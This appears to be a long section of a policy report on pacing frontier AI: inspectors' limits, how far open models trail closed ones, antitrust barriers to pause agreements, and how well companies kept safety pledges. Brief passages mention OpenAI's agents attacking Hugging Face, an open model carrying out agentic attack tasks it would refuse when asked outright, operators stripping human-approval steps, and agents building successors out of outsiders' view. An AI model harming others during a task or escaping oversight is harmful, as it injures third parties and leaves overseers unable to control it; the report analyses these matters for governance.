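Speaking out carries risks in the United States as well. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for a "breach of trust" and defended the decision after they accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The researchers said their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according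 to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Whichever side is right about the cause, the firings could also discourage staff from talking to evaluators.

Under the rules of OpenAI's pilot, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so a worried employee could not approach them in confidence. California's AI law protects some safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or their managers. But it does not mention embedded evaluators, and breaking a promise to a rival company might not count as such a danger.

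The risk is greater in China. Wuhan police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in January 2020 for warning colleagues about a new virus. The country's espionage law covers any material related to national security, so a Chinese engineer who told American inspectors about a hidden project could go to prison, as could an American who revealed a secret government project to Chinese inspectors. Each country would have to change its law to protect people who report breaches to the inspectors, and employees would have to believe that the protection would outlast the agreement.

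Interviews can mislead when the people being questioned are afraid, as happened in Iraq. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to question Iraqi scientists in private and to take them and their families abroad for interviews. Many scientists still refused to talk without an official or a tape recorder in the room. American officials took this as a sign that they were hiding banned weapons, but there were none. Inspectors in a country that punishes informants should therefore give little weight to silence or to similarly worded denials from several employees.

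### What an evaluator can tell the public, a government and a rival

The public learns the least from inspectors. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI keeps for internal use, but it may publish only its findings about released models. Internal models may be doing much of a company's research, so this restriction withholds the findings most relevant to an agreement on automation. Publication may also be delayed, since Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw, but the other parties to an agreement might then learn of a breach only after it had ended. Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that for now the laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

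A government could receive the full report in confidence. Bank examiners already work this way. Their agencies see almost everything, and the law generally forbids them to publish it. The unredacted version of Transluce's report will instead go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. But even a fully informed government might keep quiet about a breach if it wanted its companies to stay ahead of China's.

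Rival companies mostly learn what the public learns. Cotra writes that people have tried to share evidence privately between laboratories and found it very difficult, for social and legal reasons. A rival state would have even less evidence it could rely on, since the Chinese government has no reason to trust an American non-profit that works in Anthropic's offices with Anthropic's permission.

Inspecting a whole lab would show the rival state nearly everything in it, far more than that state needs to check compliance. The two governments could instead form a joint team that reported only breaches. Its members would still have to see the lab's secrets, so each government would want to vet the other's inspectors, as OpenAI vets Transluce's, and could use the vetting to keep out the best ones.

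## How long can leaders set the terms before followers catch up?

An agreement among the leading developers binds only them, and inspectors can enter only the companies that let them in. How long the agreement's terms matter depends on follower lag, the time a trailing developer needs to match what the leaders can already do. Most estimates from 2026 put that lag between three and eight months.

### How far behind are the followers?

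The newest estimate, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), is also one of the shortest. The best open-weight model on 3 December was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The first publicly available closed model to reach its score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, but it grew by a day each day because Kimi's score stayed the same. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

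The four-month average from Epoch AI smooths out such swings. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the leading closed model was not clearly better. Epoch AI counted an open model as level if the model came out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the test scores. The lag would have been six months if the open model had needed a higher score outright.

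In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer gap, with DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing, with models in place of students and tasks in place of exam questions. Each model has an ability θ (theta) and each task a difficulty δ (here not a discount factor), and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to all the results and found that DeepSeek's model was about as able as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old.

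DeepSeek's own results put the same model only two months behind. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44% and 60%. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, so the private results are probably a better guide to how models perform on unfamiliar work.

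The lag also varies by skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model six months behind overall but only four months behind at hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in October.

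| Source | Month (2026) | Follower | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | Best open-weight models, January to May | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | 6 overall, 4 at hacking |
| UK AISI | July | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 at hacking |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 at hacking |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

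Researchers disagree about whether open models' lag behind closed ones is shrinking. UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) timed how long open models took to match the first closed model of each new kind. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 to match the first agent, and each generation took about half as long to match as the one before. But there have been only three generations, and Epoch AI's average lag, which was three months until October 2025, has since risen slightly to four. In a separate Epoch AI comparison, Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

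None of these figures covers models that the leaders keep to themselves. If Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues assume, the company had almost four months to use that model before releasing Claude Fable 5. For an agreement about automated research, the leaders' advantage in internal models may matter more than their advantage in public ones.

### How long would a lead last?

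Suppose the leaders are L months ahead and slow to a fraction r of their former pace, while followers keep up the old pace. The gap shrinks by 1 − r months every month, so the followers reach parity after

L/(1 − r) months.

A seven-month lead, the average over Chinese models, lasts seven months if the leaders stop completely and 14 months if they continue at half pace. A three-month lead lasts three and six months in the same two cases.

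A gentler slowdown makes the lead last longer, but leaders still lose it once they have delayed their progress by the length of the lead. If they are seven months ahead, they can use up that lead by stopping for seven months or by working at half pace for 14. Either way, they end up seven months behind where they would have been. If they want to stay three months ahead, they can delay their progress by only four months.

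The answer changes if followers copy. Let c be the share of their progress that depends on the leaders' latest work. When the leaders slow to r, that share slows too, and the followers' pace falls to (1 − c) + cr. The gap then closes at (1 − c)(1 − r) per month, and parity comes after

L/[(1 − c)(1 − r)] months.

| Leaders' pace | 3-month lead, no copying | 7-month lead, no copying | 7-month lead, half copied | 7-month lead, 80% copied |
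|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 3 months | 7 months | 14 months | 35 months |
| Half | 6 months | 14 months | 28 months | 70 months |
| Three-quarters | 12 months | 28 months | 56 months | 140 months |

The leaders can now delay for a total of L/(1 − c) before followers catch up. Gaining the extra year that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk would require followers to depend on the leaders for at least 42% of their progress if the lead is seven months, or 75% if it is three. For two extra years, the shares are 71% and 88%.

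These figures probably overstate how long the leaders would stay ahead, because the formula assumes that copying slows as soon as the leaders do. Followers would have months of existing work left to learn from. If they could copy it at their usual speed, they would still catch up about seven months after the leaders stopped completely, however much they relied on copying. Only then would they run out of material and slow to the pace of their own research. Relying on copying may therefore do more to keep followers from overtaking the leaders than to keep them from catching up.

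Both formulas also assume that followers have been moving as fast as the leaders. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled makes this less certain. If followers were moving at only half the leaders' new speed, they would need 14 months to cover seven months of the leaders' recent progress, and the leaders could halve their pace without the gap shrinking. A lag measured from past scores therefore does not establish how long followers will take to cover the same distance.

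### How followers catch up

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute stay so close behind them. These developers can copy methods, train on the leaders' outputs, or make their own discoveries, but only their own discoveries could take them past the leaders.

Methods spread quickly even when companies publish little. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, several developers followed within months, some using several times less compute. But followers still need to experiment even when they know a method works. MiniMax and Z.ai, for example, use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. A new training run might also take three months,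 while the leaders keep advancing.

Distillation, which means training on a leader's outputs, probably helps followers the most. Epoch AI guesses that it lets them approach the leaders' broad abilities with several times less compute, though not ten times less. Researchers can pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability with only about four billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Smaller copies lose more of the original's ability. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics test, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

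In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at hacking, despite its high overall ranking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could be the reason. American companies block many requests for attack code, which would leave less of it for others to copy.

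Followers can also get more computing power. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and other researchers linked to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the United States can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. But American companies have access to only about ten times as much as Chinese companies, because the Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent American chips. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips rented in Thailand.

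Stealing a leader's weights would close the gap at once, whatever the values of r and c. The thief would have the same model but not the researchers or chips that produced it, so theft alone would let the thief catch up but not take the lead. If the leaders had agreed to stop advancing, however, they could not respond by pulling ahead again. Any plan to slow down therefore makes good security more important.

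Fist and colleagues put the American lead at about eight months and cite an industry estimate that stopping distillation could add seven more. If that is right, the followers are this close in large part because they copy the leaders' outputs. The estimate does not give a value for c, because it describes how far behind the followers would be without copying, not how fast they would move if the leaders slowed down.

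### What open weights do to rules on autonomy

A company that sells access to a closed model has some control over how its customers' agents behave. It can make human approval the default, look for misuse and close accounts. If the weights are open, whoever runs the model decides how much a person reviews. The approval step is part of the software around the model, so an operator can leave it out, and the developer may never know.

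According to UK AISI, developers also permanently lose the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw a model once people can download copies, because all three depend on controlling access to it. Operators can often remove a model's trained refusals too, and sometimes they don't need to. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks that had it build working attacks as an agent.

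The leaders' rules therefore cover everyone only until an open model becomes capable enough. Suppose Anthropic had required human approval for certain actions when it released Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September 2026. By 4 November, anyone with enough hardware could have downloaded a model with a similar score and run it without that requirement. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, describes this as a shrinking gap between a "controllable frontier" and a "lawless openly diffused frontier".

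Hardware requirements slow the spread of advanced models a little. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At one byte each, the parameters would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, so most people would have to rent a machine or pay a hosting company. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

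A rule about dangerous uses fails once an open model is good enough to cause the harm, even if that model trails the leaders. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, an open model months behind the best ones at hacking, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A pacing agreement, by contrast, fails only if an outsider threatens to pass the leaders.

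Open models are less likely to do that, partly because the leaders can study them and borrow any new idea. Some followers are also becoming less open. Alibaba has leaned towards closed releases, and Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories now tend to keep their best models private. Open models could therefore fall further behind even if Chinese developers stay as close to the leaders as they are now.

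Open-weight models have benefits that could be lost if leaders who want norms on autonomy opposed open weights altogether. Organisations can run these models without sending their data to anyone, and safety researchers can study them in ways that closed models do not allow. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

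### Could the United States slow down alone?

*America First* argues for slowing alone on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model and that the followers would slow down too. The first claim became harder to defend after the release of Kimi K3. In Moonshot's own published results, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of 35 benchmarks, so Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) went too far in treating the release as the end of the American advantage. Still, a rival that wins a third of the tests is close, and a three-month lead would be too short to allow a long pause unless the followers depended very heavily on copying.

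*America First* also points out that American companies could release new abilities more slowly without slowing their internal work nearly as much. That would protect the lead by giving followers less to copy. It would do much less for human control, because AI agents could keep building their successors inside the companies, where outsiders would see even less of the results.

Others fear that any slowdown would hand the lead to China. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States should build a lead of 12 to 24 months, partly because a close race would push companies to release models without enough safety work. A long halt could lose the lead, but a short delay would erode it slowly. If each new generation takes six months, a 14-day wait before using a new model for research slows the leaders by at most 7%. At that rate, a seven-month lead would last about eight years and a three-month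 lead about three and a half years. With a 90-day wait, the same leads would last about 21 months and nine months. The leaders could therefore try a short wait alone without quickly losing their lead, though it would also give them little extra time.

Fist and colleagues think that tighter chip controls, better security and action against distillation could extend the lead to more than two years. The leaders could then give up a year of progress and still be a year ahead. This is a more convincing way to reconcile caution with competition than hoping that followers will slow down by themselves. But it depends on governments closing loopholes that have stayed open for years. And Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects the recent pressure on Chinese developers to leave them at most nine months behind.

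The leaders may also be able to influence followers without slowing their progress. Anthropic expects that whichever country's AI the world adopts will shape the rules for using it. A large customer could buy only agents that keep approval records, and a standards body could define what those records must contain. Followers that wanted to sell to that customer would have to comply, even if their models were as capable as the leaders'.

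Leaders' ability to set the terms depends on whether customers keep buying from them. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their combined tests. But other users are leaving for cheaper models. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026) that these can handle many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the price. By August 2026, Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing twice as much text a day as OpenAI's service for software developers had in late March. Official standards also have a gap, since the White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly excludes open ones.

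Cloud companies have more control over open models, because the largest of these models need data-centre hardware. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle could require customers who run powerful agents to keep a person in charge of certain decisions, whoever built the model. They could not impose this on states or large companies with their own chips, which are the followers most able to threaten the leaders. They would also need to monitor their customers, many of whom rent private machines to avoid this. A cloud company that imposed such terms alone could lose business to a less demanding competitor, so each would want the others to adopt them first.

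## May competing AI companies lawfully agree to hold back?

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so cloud companies that each wanted the others to go first could not safely agree to move together. AI developers face the same restriction. In the United States, an agreement to slow down could expose them to years of litigation. In September 2026, four customers sued over an alleged agreement of this kind.

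### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements as illegal per se, which means that once a plaintiff proves that rivals fixed prices, divided up customers or restricted output, the court does not ask whether they had good reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, under which they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Two bakers who agree to bake fewer loaves break the law whatever their motive, but a court would look at the effects of an agreement to share a laboratory for testing flour.

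*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a joint pause as, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, which resembles an agreement to limit output. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output without further inquiry. It made an exception in that case because teams cannot play one another without agreed rules, though the college association still lost. AI developers could ask for the same treatment on the grounds that judges have little experience of agreements to pause. But they would struggle to argue that their product depends on a pause, since they already sell it without one.

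Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. An association of engineers once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". No court has decided the question for AI, but Felstead thinks one might be more lenient because a catastrophe would largely harm people who had bought nothing from the companies.

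The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all enforce section 1, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If a slowdown cost ten million subscribers $2 a month each in lost value, their losses after a year would be $240 million, and the companies could owe $720 million.

### Coordinated pausing and the law

The most developed proposal for a joint pause comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who published it in 2023. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its five steps:

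1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only once they meet set safety thresholds.

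The legal difficulty arises at the third step, when a company's rivals also stop work even though their own models have not failed any evaluation. The first company is only making a decision about its own dangerous product. How a court would view the rivals' decision depends on why they stop, and Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme.

| Version | Why the other developers pause | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
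|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides alone, under public pressure | Little |
| Pausing agreement | They have promised one another in a contract | Considerable; possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each has promised the same outside auditor | Lower, but still real |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation orders it | None under antitrust law |

Pausing without an agreement carries fairly low legal risk because section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. Companies may watch one another and act alike, as long as they have not agreed to. But nobody can rely on a pause that any developer may end at any time. Anthropic has said that stopping alone would only change who is in front.

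An agreement to pause solves that problem but creates a legal one. Developers would have to promise to stop, notify one another, allow verification and accept consequences for breaking the agreement. Felstead points out that those features would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

With a mutual auditor, each developer signs a separate contract with the auditor and none with the other developers. The auditor tests all the models and tells every developer when to pause. The auditor's independence and fixed tests would help the companies argue that courts should apply the rule of reason. But one company's failed test would hold back another company's product, as a limit on output does. Courts can also treat separate contracts with a middleman as a single agreement among the companies if each knows that its rivals are signing too.

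OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but the rival would presumably have to consent to the assistance, so Felstead thinks that carrying out the promise might create an unlawful agreement.

### A duty of review or a limit on speed

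Amodei hopes the leading companies will agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Agreeing on limits carries much more legal risk than agreeing on standards.

A shared duty of human review is a standard for how companies work, and each could still train as many models as it liked and release them as soon as its reviewers had finished. Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues that courts should ordinarily judge coordination on standards and safety testing under the rule of reason. The companies could also defend the duty on grounds that antitrust law recognises, by arguing that it gives customers a more reliable product. A pacing agreement has no such ready defence, because its purpose is to make better models arrive later than they would under competition. Its justification is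 that competition has become too dangerous, which is close to what the engineers argued.

The wording of a review duty could create legal problems. If human review takes up most of a project's time, a rule that lengthens review also delays the product. A maximum number of decisions per reviewer would make the duty easier to verify, but a plaintiff could describe it as a cap on how much work the agents may do. The companies could answer that anyone can hire more reviewers. They would also be safer agreeing on a minimum amount of review than agreeing that nobody would exceed that minimum.

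Amodei's 14-day waiting period before using a new model for research falls somewhere between the two. It restricts research inside a company, not sales, but it works by delaying the next model. If rivals agreed to adopt the same period, a court could well treat the agreement as a limit on innovation.

Both kinds of agreement require companies to share information, and rivals who learn one another's release dates or prices can compete less hard without ever agreeing to. ProMarket warns that even a private alliance for sharing security information could violate section 1. An inspectorate that reported only breaches of the agreement would reduce this risk and protect trade secrets.

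### Do companies need to wait for permission?

In his essay proposing pacing, Amodei wrote that the government should help with talks between companies, or at least allow them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman, however, wrote that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need an antitrust exemption or legislation "to begin the work". Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes both statements.

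Customers who pay for the companies' chatbots filed *Buist v. Anthropic* on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to improve their products more slowly, which made subscriptions worth less. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance, and cite no leaked emails or secret meetings. They present Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk, and Altman's reply as evidence that they meant to go ahead anyway. A day later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, acknowledged that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier.

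The complaint may well fail. Several executives said that the industry should slow down, but that is not a promise by each to do so, and Lehane's remark does not establish what the companies had agreed. But the suit shows that a company can face a claim for treble damages before it has signed an agreement.

Altman's view is well supported if the work consists of testing, common standards and evaluators whom each company invites separately. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a lawyer's analysis from September, Miller also finds more room for joint safety work than one would expect from the argument over a waiver. Altman's view is much harder to defend for a binding agreement to pause or slow down, though he did not claim that it extended to one.

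Legal uncertainty can also stop lawful work. Just Security reports that because the law is unclear, companies' lawyers won't let researchers directly contact their counterparts at a rival about a security problem. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have done this because they feared regulators.

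### Three ways to change the rules

The quickest remedy is guidance from the enforcement agencies. They issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, withdrew them in December 2024, and asked the public in February 2026 what should replace them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, asked for safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Safe harbours are categories of conduct that the agencies promise not to challenge. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states how it would respond to a specific plan.

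The old guidelines would have been poorly suited to a pause. They gave special protection to joint research only if at least three independent research efforts outside the collaboration could serve as close substitutes. If only the five developers with the most compute counted, this rule would have protected a collaboration between two of them but not three, and a pause needs all five. The small number of frontier developers may make an agreement easier to reach, but it also makes the agreement look more like a cartel because customers have no alternative supplier.

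Guidance also leaves companies exposed to lawsuits, since it does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, and the next administration can withdraw it. Informal approval is no safer. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme on the grounds that federal officials had known about it and tolerated it.

Congress could give firmer protection with an exemption. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses if the companies notify the agencies. The subscribers in the example above could then recover $240 million instead of $720 million. But the act does not cover agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes amending it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, under a process that is transparent,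 limited in time and open to review.

Another precedent is a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaching antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for the risks of frontier models. The draft covers exchanging "information or assistance", so it would help companies warn one another but might not cover a promise to stop.

Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. No exemption had become law when the *Buist* plaintiffs filed their complaint. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One feared that the technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete.

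The third remedy is for the government to impose the limit itself. If a statute required every frontier developer to stop at a given capability, companies that obeyed would not be conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. President Trump has rejected calls to regulate AI. Companies may still jointly ask for such a law, and the *Buist* plaintiffs say they don't object to that.

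### The position in Europe

An American exemption would not protect companies that sell in the European Union. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty bans agreements between companies that restrict competition, and gives limits on technical development as an example. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though the companies had not fixed prices.

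Agreements can be exempt from the EU ban on anticompetitive agreements if they promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit and restrict competition no more than necessary. The EU has a special exemption for joint research, partly because such research can bring new products to market sooner, whereas a pause would delay them. Common safety duties are less of a problem because the AI Act already imposes some on each developer separately, so companies can comply without agreeing anything with their rivals.

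### Would an agreement protect the leaders?

Many critics think the companies want protection from competitors. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that companies seeking regulation were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that everyone should be deeply suspicious if they also wanted an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson does not oppose all cooperation, since he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". By October the administration was calling it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

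The leaders could gain in several ways. A team of 25 reviewers is a small expense for Anthropic but a large one for a start-up with 50 employees. Leaders who agreed to slow down could also keep charging customers the same while saving much of the money they now spend competing with one another. Whoever writes the safety standard can base it on their own methods. One expert in the Chamber's survey noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

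The usual reply is that a narrow agreement can include safeguards. A rule could exempt small developers, as California's AI law exempts them from its main duties. An outside body could run the tests, admit any developer that met the standard and decide when a pause ended. The agreement could forbid the companies to discuss prices. Even the *Buist* complaint does not allege that the companies' safety fears are fake.

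A better reply to the charge of entrenchment is that a capability threshold would stop the leaders first, which makes it a poor way to protect a monopoly. But this defence is weaker if the leaders also obtain tighter chip controls and action against distillation to make the pause last, because those measures would protect their market too. The plans most likely to work are therefore the hardest to defend against that charge.

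Critics also have an objection unrelated to profit, which is that a private agreement would let a handful of executives decide how fast an important technology develops. Supporters can answer that the winner of an unrestrained race might hold far more power than any group of companies that watched one another. That answer supports having a limit, but it doesn't show that the companies should set it. One of the Chamber's experts thought the developers had shown that they lacked the incentive to protect the public, and preferred regulation to any exemption. Under regulation, elected officials would be accountable for the limit, though the companies would still lobby over where to set it.

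## What have AI companies pledged, and have they kept to it?

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased model weights from theft and reporting publicly what their models could do. Nine more companies had joined by the summer of 2024. None of the commitments limited how much work a company could hand over to AI.

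Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). On average, the companies earned slightly more than half of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, and publishing details of a security system can help thieves, so a company with a zero might have guarded its weights well and not said so. But without that disclosure, the public could not tell which companies were protecting their weights.

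Even a pledge with a number in it can be hard for outsiders to check. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on the control of future, much more capable AI. In May 2024, just after OpenAI disbanded the team, Fortune cited people familiar with its work who said that it had never received anything close to that amount and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for more computing power. OpenAI had never said how it would measure the fifth or when the team would get it.

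At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, went further by each promising to publish a safety framework that defined the level at which risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level.

Twelve companies published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practice on each criterion from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%. These scores measure the quality of the written policies, so a company could follow its policy and still score badly.

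Some disputes were about whether a company had kept its word. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety information about the model weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. The commitments set no deadline for publishing safety information, so each side could defend its interpretation.

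### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Several companies have safety policies that depend partly on what their competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its policy so that it may relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the decision, and to avoid meaningfully increasing the overall danger. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted some protections might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

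Anthropic made the largest change. In its 2023 policy, it committed to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would consider a delay if it believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that commitments by one company made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish more about its risks, including the reports that METR later criticised.

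The companies' reasoning is understandable, since one developer's caution may do little to reduce the danger once a rival has released a dangerous model. But such clauses make every company's safeguards depend on the least reliable company. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of dropping a certain safeguard in a given year. If each decides independently, any one developer's safeguard has a 90% chance of surviving the year. If all five drop theirs as soon as one does, the chance falls to 59%. The real clauses permit a company to relax its rules but don't require it to, so they should weaken safeguards less than in this example.

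California's law has since made these policies partly binding. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, and the state can fine it if it does not. It may still change the framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change.

### Offers and appeals in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic offered to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. The offer required nothing of Anthropic until others slowed down or paused, and there was no accepted method for verifying that they had. If every developer made its pledge conditional on others acting first, none would act.

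Treaties can avoid this problem by requiring a minimum number of ratifications before they take effect. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it restricted, had ratified it, so no country had to cut its use alone. AI developers could likewise sign a promise that bound none of them until a stated number had signed. Anthropic's statement had no such condition, though other developers could at least see from it what the company might accept.

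In June, the federal government also introduced its own voluntary scheme through an executive order that asks companies to give officials early access to their models (Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026). The final order allowed 30 days for the review, down from 90 in an earlier version. The same month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the measures safety advocates had sought until then, such as transparency laws and export controls, were not enough.

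Companies and officials then worked out the details in private. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those who met officials at the White House in early August. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, policy advocates asked President Trump to publish the framework. While the terms stayed secret, the public could not judge whether a company was keeping to them.

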